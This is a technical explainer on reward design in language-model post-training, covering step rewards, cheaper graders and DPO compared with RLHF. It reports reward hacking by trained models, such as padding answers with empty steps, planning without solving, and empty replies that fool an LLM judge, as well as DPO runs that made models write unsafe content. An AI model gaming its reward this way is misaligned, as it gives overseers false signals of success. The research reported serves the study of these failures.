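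To compare how the models behave, researchers would have to include the later chat training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since refusals depend heavily on it. They could take two of the Qwen team's models, one balanced within micro-batches and one over the whole batch, give them identical chat training and compare their answers. The balancing method used during chat training could matter too. Li notes that chat training changes the mix of text and therefore the load on each expert, and lists as an open question whether developers should keep balancing the experts at this stage or freeze the router.

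## Step rewards and cheaper graders for language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose results they can check, such as math questions and programming tasks. The reference objective is a correct final result, confirmed by a full check. A model seldom earns this reward on problems it rarely solves, and the check may be slow or take a lot of compute. Developers therefore change the objective, either by rewarding intermediate steps so that the model gets a signal sooner, or by replacing the full check with one that takes less time or compute.

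A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why rare rewards are a problem. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and attempt i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Even when an attempt succeeds, working out which actions contributed is especially hard for language-model agents because they choose from a vast range of actions, according to *Depth Before Breadth* (2026).

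### Adding up step scores

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether these scores help a model that already gets a reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on math problems. Their control run rewarded only correct final answers.

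The researchers needed examples of good and bad steps to train the process reward model. They had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the continuations reached the right answer. This takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations and they sampled 16 solutions per question. The labels are also lenient, because a pointless step can count as correct if a continuation still reaches the right answer.

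The model trained on these scores learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them only a single word or an emoji. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote five vague steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Its final steps included "ready" and "nothing", which scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but the whole response earned 146 points.

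Padding increases the total reward because step scores are never negative. The five vague steps add up to 4.78. A correct final answer is worth 5 points in this setup, so a correct solution with those step scores would score 9.78. A wrong solution with the same five scores and 100 filler steps worth 0.15 each would score 19.78.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. One, called Clip, replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps cost points. The other, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and ignores the last step. Most of the terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and only the first step's score remains. With a threshold of 0.9, the step rewards in the example add up to:

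| Method | Five steps | Five steps and 100 filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.78 | 19.78 |
| Clip | 0 | −75 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 |

The model can still raise its Delta total by starting with a high-scoring step, but this adds at most 1 point, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

The next table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Except where noted, the figures are for models after five passes through the training questions.

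| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only (control run) | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and plain step scores, after one pass | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Training with the plain step scores left the model much worse than before. The control run did not have this problem, so the padding is a side effect of adding the step scores. With Clip and Delta together, the model solved only 43 more of the 5,000 test problems than the control, a gain of 0.86 percentage points. The gain was 1.15 points when the model sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token. The combination also helped most of the larger and more specialized models that the researchers tried.

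Gao and colleagues also added scores from an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the final answer is right. Accuracy was 30.57%, almost the same as the control's. They suggest that these estimates add no information when training already checks the answer directly.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that summing can fail even when the reward model gives negative scores to mistakes. They trained their process reward model on a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as correct or incorrect. In one nine-step attempt from their training runs, the first three steps only planned the solution and the other six tried to carry it out. The scores were:

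0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

These scores add up to 2.54, but those for the three planning steps alone add up to 2.71, so the model would have scored higher by planning and then stopping. Models trained on summed scores did learn to plan without solving anything.

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when the model also received rewards for correct answers. The model's average on five math benchmarks fell from 39.5% before reinforcement learning to about 30% by step 80.

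The researchers' repair is to value a solution by its worst step. In the example this is the seventh, with a score of −0.70. That step and the six before it all receive −0.70, because they led to the mistake, and the last two receive zero. Writing more good steps no longer raises the total. In practice, the researchers multiply each score r_i by a weight

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

and then add up the results as usual. They set T to 0.1, which gives the worst step in the example about 82% of the weight.

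The researchers trained three models with this method and compared them with a control rewarded only for correct answers. A third version used step scores throughout and also checked the answers to a random tenth of the problems. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answers only (control) | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
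| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

On one benchmark, the runs with step scores reached the control's accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The gains in final accuracy are less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined version beat the control by 5 points, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

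The table also reports the best saved version from each run, so it doesn't show what happened later in training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on step scores alone, its answers suddenly got worse at training step 270 while its step rewards kept rising. It had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. A reply with no mathematics also contains no mathematical mistakes, so even its worst step can score well. This failure occurred in every experiment that used step scores alone.

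Checking a tenth of the answers kept training about as stable as in the control, but it did not prevent a collapse at step 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Four steps earlier, the answer checker had begun to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct. A filter that gave these responses no reward helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the filter missed.

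### Why DeepSeek avoided step scores

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, without a process reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company explains that it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also take a lot of compute and complicate training.

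DeepSeek gives a related reason for preferring GRPO to a method that predicts the final reward from a partial response. Models that reason at length often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, so an unfinished response is a poor guide to the final answer. A step score has much the same problem if a mistaken step leads the model to notice and correct its error.

R1-Zero's results suggest that a strong starting model may not need step rewards. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If a model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one success about 93% of the time, giving the model something to learn from. A weaker model or harder problems would leave many more groups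 without a success.

DeepSeek used a neural reward model for helpfulness, where rules cannot check the answer. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. For the final R1, the company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage.

### Easier tasks and temporary partial credit

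Developers can also use a curriculum, which makes success more common at the start of training and increases the difficulty later. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of curricula, which change the order of tasks, the point where each attempt starts, or the reward.

Choosing tasks by difficulty does not change the reward for each task. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025), for example, describes a method that favours the problem categories with the largest average absolute advantage. If the model solves a problem with probability p, that average is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.6 when p is 0.1, and 0 when the model always or never succeeds. The method therefore favours problems that the model solves about half the time, but a correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

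Starting an attempt near the end of a worked solution, then moving the start further back, also leaves the final reward unchanged. Neither kind of curriculum rewards the model for a wrong answer, but both can still affect the finished model. They give it more practice on some tasks than others, and a model with limited capacity may do better on those tasks at the expense of the rest.

Early in training, a staged reward gives credit for something short of full success. The survey describes DELTA-Code, a method that first rewards a program for the share of tests it passes and later only for passing all of them. On a yes-or-no problem where half the tests expect "no", a program that always prints "no" earns 0.5 in the early stage and nothing in the later one. Another method, SRL, first rewards actions that resemble an expert's, then rewards correct outcomes.

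*Planner-R1* (2025) trains an agent to write plans under many constraints, using a reward that changes in stages. At first, the agent gets partial credit for the share of constraints it satisfies. The reward then gives more weight to satisfying whole categories of constraints, and in the last stage only a plan that passes every check earns any credit. A plan that meets nine of ten constraints earns most of the credit early in training and none at the end.

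If the last stage rewards only the final result, the best policy in that stage is the same as under the reference objective. But a short final stage may not remove habits learned in earlier stages. For example, an agent that has learned to satisfy the nine easy constraints and ignore the tenth may never produce a complete plan by chance, and the final reward would then give it nothing to learn from.

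Some designs give partial credit while trying to prevent bad habits. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) breaks a hard problem into a series of smaller ones and gives credit only for those solved before the first failure. If a model solves the first, second and fourth of four subproblems, the method changes its results from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0). The model therefore cannot earn credit by guessing a later answer without solving the subproblems that lead to it.

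*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit for reaching the same intermediate conclusions as a reference solution. Rewarding each conclusion separately could favour a model that follows the reference closely over one that finds a shortcut, so the method also gives full credit for any conclusion that a later one makes unnecessary. The best policies are then the same as under a reward for the final answer alone, and the method therefore needs no later stage to remove the partial credit.

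Studies that compare staged rewards with fixed ones do not always include the reference objective. *DHRCL* (2026) trained code models with rewards for valid syntax, running without errors, passing tests and resembling a reference program in structure. Changing the reward in response to trends in training worked better than a fixed combination or a preset schedule. This shows that the timing mattered, but a fixed combination that includes partial credit is itself an edited objective. The reward for structural resemblance made programs look more like the reference but raised the share that passed all tests by only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers regard the resemblance as its main effect and the better test results as a possible secondary benefit.

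### Comparing code instead of running it

Fully checking a patch (a set of code changes) for real software means applying it and running the project's tests. DeepSeek says that slow evaluation kept it from using large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, and that R1 therefore improved little on such tasks. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided the tests altogether, because running them takes a lot of compute and many projects lack a ready-made environment to run them in.

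The researchers, most of them at Meta, collected bug fixes that developers had accepted into public software projects. They gave the model a description of each bug and the relevant files, then compared the model's patch with the developers' patch. A patch in the wrong format received −1. Any other patch received a similarity score from 0 to 1, calculated by a standard Python text-comparison function. Training took 1,600 steps of 512 attempts each, so comparing text instead of running tests avoided about 819,000 rounds of testing.

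Text similarity is only loosely related to whether code works. Suppose the correct fix is the line `if x >= 10:`. The Python function gives the incorrect line `if x > 10:` a similarity of 0.95, because it differs by one character. The line `if not x < 10:` does the same thing as the correct fix for any ordinary number, but it scores only 0.72. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well.

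The reward nevertheless produced a model that could fix real bugs. The researchers used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real projects. Given the right files and one attempt at each problem, the original model fixed 5.4% and the trained model 34.8%. Formatting caused many of the original model's failures, since only 12.2% of its edits had the correct format. A version trained to imitate worked examples formatted its edits correctly about as often as the reinforcement learning model but fixed only 29.6% of the problems.

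The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 problems when it also had to find the right files and could generate 500 candidate patches per problem. At this stage, Wei and colleagues ran tests to choose among the candidates, 250,000 in all. They acknowledge that so much sampling may be impractical where running code takes substantial resources.

They also trained a version that received 1 for an exact copy of the developers' patch and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. Its average reward stayed near zero, and it learned to fix fewer bugs. This shows that partial credit for similarity helped, but an exact match is even stricter than the tests, which accept any patch that works. The researchers report no control run with rewards from tests, so it is unknown whether the similarity reward made the model more likely to imitate the look of a fix, or how many more bugs it might have learned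 to fix if it had been rewarded for passing tests.

DeepSeek-R1, whose training included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems with tests, solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified. It can't serve as the control because it is much larger and was trained very differently.

Developers can also save time without changing the objective. DeepSeek, for example, computed its programming rewards by running code, which was slow. It hid much of the delay by running these checks while other parts of the system generated and scored more responses.

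### A language model as the judge

Many questions have a known answer that people can express in different ways. Simple rules may reject a correct response because of its wording, and people are too slow to check every response. Developers therefore often use another language model to compare each response with a reference answer.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which grading by a language model failed completely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and the reference answer, and output yes or no. A yes earned a reward of 1.

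During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge rated about 90% of these empty responses correct.

The researchers then gave judges ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to questions from five benchmarks. The table shows how often each judge wrongly accepted them. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

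| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged ordinary responses well. Its agreement with human graders was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On VerifyBench, a test of answer checkers, it was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule-based checker for mathematics. But ordinary responses rarely consist of a colon or a heading, and reinforcement learning makes any response that earns a reward more common. Even a rare kind of mistake by the judge can therefore come to dominate training.

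Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. Tests that removed the question from the judge's instructions support this explanation. On grade-school math problems, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and for these the judge often needs to see the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

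Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was less reliable. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one.

The most effective fix was to train the judge on examples of the problem. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these openings and 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, so it had not just become stricter about everything.

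These tests used a fixed list of responses, and the researchers report no new training run with the repaired judge. A model trained against that judge for thousands of steps might find a different weakness. The researchers also plot the run that collapsed next to one that did not, but they do not say what graded the answers in the second run. The comparison can't show how the same model would have behaved with a full check, although a careful human grader would not have rewarded "Thought Process:".

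### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero shows that training closer to the reference objective doesn't always give better behaviour. DeepSeek put no constraints on the content of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before its answer. Some useful habits emerged, and words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common during training. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

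A reward for correct answers is indifferent to the language of the reasoning, so nothing in it discouraged switching. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing arose because the model's initial training text was mostly in those two languages. When it trained R1, the company added a language-consistency reward equal to

(words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

If 80 of 100 words are in the target language, the model receives 0.8 on top of its other rewards.

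To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, once with the language reward and once without. The reward kept the model's language consistent throughout training, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. The model did about as well on mathematics in both runs, but slightly worse on programming with the reward.

DeepSeek added the language reward to make the reasoning readable, not to save time or compute, so it is not an objective edit as defined here. The comparison still matters for judging such edits, because the run without the language reward shows that a model can mix languages in its reasoning even when it is trained without step scores. A developer who found the same fault in a model trained with step scores could easily have blamed the scores.

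Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the language reward. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, against 46.6% for R1-Zero, and 79.8% on the AIME, against 77.9%. But DeepSeek also trained R1 on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, then on about 800,000 further examples, and finally with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Even with the language reward, R1 may still reason and reply in English when someone writes to it in a language other than Chinese or English, the two languages DeepSeek optimized it for.

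## Direct preference optimization in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback

No program can fully check whether an answer is helpful, tactful or safe, the way one can check a math answer or a bug fix, so developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes a lot of compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces RLHF with a single loss on a fixed set of comparisons.

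### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x,y) to answer y for prompt x. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

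σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher than another, people are expected to choose it 73% of the time. The model's loss is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

In the second stage, the language model π writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning maximizes

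E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from π, so it grows as π produces more answers that π₀ would rarely produce. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Developers have usually maximized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that also trains a value network to predict rewards.

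RLHF is the reference objective here, although it is already a compromise, because a developer with unlimited resources would have people judge new answers throughout training. *D2PO* (2024) found that updating the rewards during training gave better results than relying on the initial comparisons.

### From the reward to a single loss

The derivation of DPO starts from a known formula for the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective:

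π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the starting model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the best policy gives the first answer a probability of 88%.

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

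r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)))

The developer trains the language model directly on this loss. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. The gradient raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

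*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that DPO needs no reward model or value network, and that it skips the usually slow step of generating new answers during training. Counting the starting model, PPO uses four networks and DPO uses two. Generating answers took most of the energy in post-training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, though the share is probably smaller in ordinary preference training, where answers are shorter.

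DPO also needs less tuning than PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems with PPO. With a small batch and basic settings, the share of introductory problems the model solved within five attempts fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Better settings raised that share to 44.4%. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and dialogue in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

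### When the two methods agree

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that can be written as an implicit reward. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are unlimited comparisons covering all possible answers, and the networks can represent both the true reward and the best policy.

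Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how this can lead DPO to a wrong result even with unlimited, accurate data. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third.

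If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, people mostly choose A. With β = 2, DPO fits these choices by setting θ to about 0.5. The probability of B, the best answer, falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower θ, making B more likely.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the best policy. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter model agreed with both results.

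Shi and colleagues also found that DPO uses limited data less efficiently than a separate reward model does. A reward model only has to score finished answers, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of individual tokens, so the language model has to learn how each token affects the rewards of everything that could follow. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models did better when data was scarce.

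DPO's guarantees also require broader coverage than RLHF's. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if the starting model gives a reasonable probability to every answer that any policy might give. RLHF needs this only for policies near the starting model, because it samples from the current model and penalizes any drift it finds from the starting model.

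In an example from Xu and colleagues, the starting model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The training data has one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has a probability of zero, even if the first has 10% and the third 90%. Under RLHF, any probability for the third answer would make the KL penalty infinite. The example doesn't show that training would produce this result, but in a small simulation with eight possible answers, DPO did raise the probability from 11% to 23% for an answer that was missing from the comparisons.

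### How both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log probabilities, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never". With invented numbers, the outcome could be either of these:

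| Answer | Before training | Intended result | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 96% | 32% |
| Never | 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Yes | 3% | 1.5% | 62% |
| Anything else | 2% | 1% | 5.6% |

In both outcomes, "No" goes from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to about 63 times as likely, and the loss, with β = 0.1, falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

The bad outcome can arise from how a language model chooses words. The model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and each word's score is the dot product of that vector with the word's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose each word vector has just one component, which measures how negative the word is, with values of 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so training moves the hidden vector away from negativity. If it moves by 2 units,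 the score of "Never" falls by 4, that of "No" falls by 2, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. This produces the last column of the table.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model would make a given statement, and first trained each model briefly on suitable one-word answers. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 85% to 1% at one stage of training. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points.

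By step 25, the reversal had ended and most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no". The reversal also depended on the model's earlier training. Without the brief initial stage, OLMo-1B showed no reversal, but "Yes" rose sharply in 7 of 10 runs with Gemma-2B.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Displacement can even be useful, as in a case Song and colleagues describe where the comparisons leave out the best answer. Suppose three answers range from best to worst, each starts with a third of the probability, and people compare only the middle one with the worst. Moving the model away from the worst answer could give the best one 67%, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%, so the preferred answer would lose probability to a better one.

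### Training models to refuse

To find out which comparisons cause displacement in longer answers, Razin and colleagues developed a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, they add up the hidden vectors from which the model predicts its tokens. If H₊ is the sum for the preferred answer and H₋ the sum for the rejected one, the score is

H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

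For example, if H₊ is (3, 1), the score is 9 − 10 = −1 for a similar H₋ of (3, 0) and 3 − 10 = −7 for a very different H₋ of (0, 3). A higher score predicts a larger loss of probability for the preferred answer.

The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons for general instructions. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

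They then used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to refuse unsafe requests. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a separate reward model chose between two answers of the same type. The models already refused most unsafe requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests.

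Training made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. For instance, Llama refused twice before training to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training. Nothing in the training data was meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the change.

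The researchers compared several remedies. One kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Another added a loss for imitating the preferred answers. A third replaced the pairs with refusals and non-refusals that other models had written and people had labelled. The table includes the average change in the log probability of the preferred answers.

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Effect on refusal rates |
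|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on all pairs, with imitation loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with imitation loss |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

After training on the filtered pairs, the models refused more often even though the preferred refusals still became much less likely, so most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. A fall in the probability of the preferred answers is therefore a poor warning sign by itself.

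Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of matching pair alone also lowered refusal rates. The filtered set contained only about 18 of some 370 pairs, so training on less data may have contributed to its success. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The researchers also used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, which was five times higher for the original pairs than for the human-labelled ones. A lower learning rate on the original pairs might have done less damage.

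DPO can also make models safer. *QA-LIGN* (2025) used DPO to train a model that had no safety restrictions, and the success rate of attacks fell from 34.85% after 100 steps to 18.41% after 800. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to teach models to refuse malicious requests to use software tools. Most of the models improved, but by the strictest measure even the best failed to refuse two thirds of the attacks.

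### Would reinforcement learning have avoided the problem?

No one appears to have published a version of the refusal experiment that uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether replacing RLHF with DPO caused the fall in refusals or whether RLHF would have produced it too.

RLHF can correct a model that starts complying with unsafe requests, because it samples answers from the model during training and a good reward model would give the compliant ones low scores. DPO never samples from the model during training, so it gets no such feedback. But a reward model trained on the same comparisons, which are mostly pairs of refusals, might learn which refusals sound better without learning that refusing is better than complying.

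The closest comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for safety and helpfulness. When both answers were safe, the more helpful one counted as better. Otherwise, the safer one did. Separate evaluation models scored the results. Each of the three indented rows adds a change to the row above it.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
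|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| – with initial training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| – without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| – without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds with new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Here ordinary DPO improved safety, but far less than PPO. As in the refusal experiment, removing pairs with matching labels helped. In the four-round version, before each round, the model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them. This made the DPO model as safe as the PPO model, though still less helpful.

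*D2PO* also suggests that new answers matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Applying the DPO loss to newly sampled answers labelled by a fixed reward model beat ordinary DPO in all four settings, while PPO with a fixed reward model did worse than ordinary DPO in two of them. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO scored 1.907 after training on 20,000 easy comparisons but only 1.859 after training on all 80,000, whereas PPO benefited from using all the prompts.

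In another test by Xu and colleagues, on competitive programming, DPO reduced the share of problems solved from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote meaningless code. PPO raised the share to 22.4%. But PPO's rewards came from running the programs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing a learned reward model with DPO.

Reinforcement learning can have a related problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, the method described in the previous section, on math problems. They updated a model on one question at a time and measured how the probability of its correct attempts changed. The probability barely rose for some questions and fell for others. The incorrect attempts at these questions were often nearly right, so penalizing them also penalized the steps they shared with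 correct attempts.

When Deng and colleagues ignored the incorrect attempts, correct ones usually gained more probability, but average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO, so penalizing wrong answers helped overall. They instead reduced the penalty only for the tokens that most harm the correct attempts. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a more severe version of the problem in models that learn to use a search engine, where long, unlikely failed attempts can dominate the gradient and make training collapse. Both studies rewarded correct answers, so they don't show how often RLHF would make a model less likely to refuse.

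### Repairs and current use

Some modifications to DPO restore part of the sampling it removed. HyPO, developed by Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but also has the model write new answers, which are used to measure and penalize its drift from the starting model. It needs no reward model or new labels. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones 50.5% of the time with HyPO, compared with 44.4% with DPO. Drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO.

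Other researchers change DPO's loss. Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to it so that the implicit reward can fit comparisons the language model cannot represent alone. In their tests, the resulting models agreed with held-out human preferences more often than models trained with DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of drift. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to an implicit reward that does not fully account for answers outside the data, and adds a penalty to correct this.

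Filtering by similarity discards data that may still be useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them differently. On UltraFeedback, its method did better than two earlier fixes, including one that adds an imitation loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps pairs of similar answers, but uses them to judge which changes to the model are improvements instead of applying the DPO loss to them.

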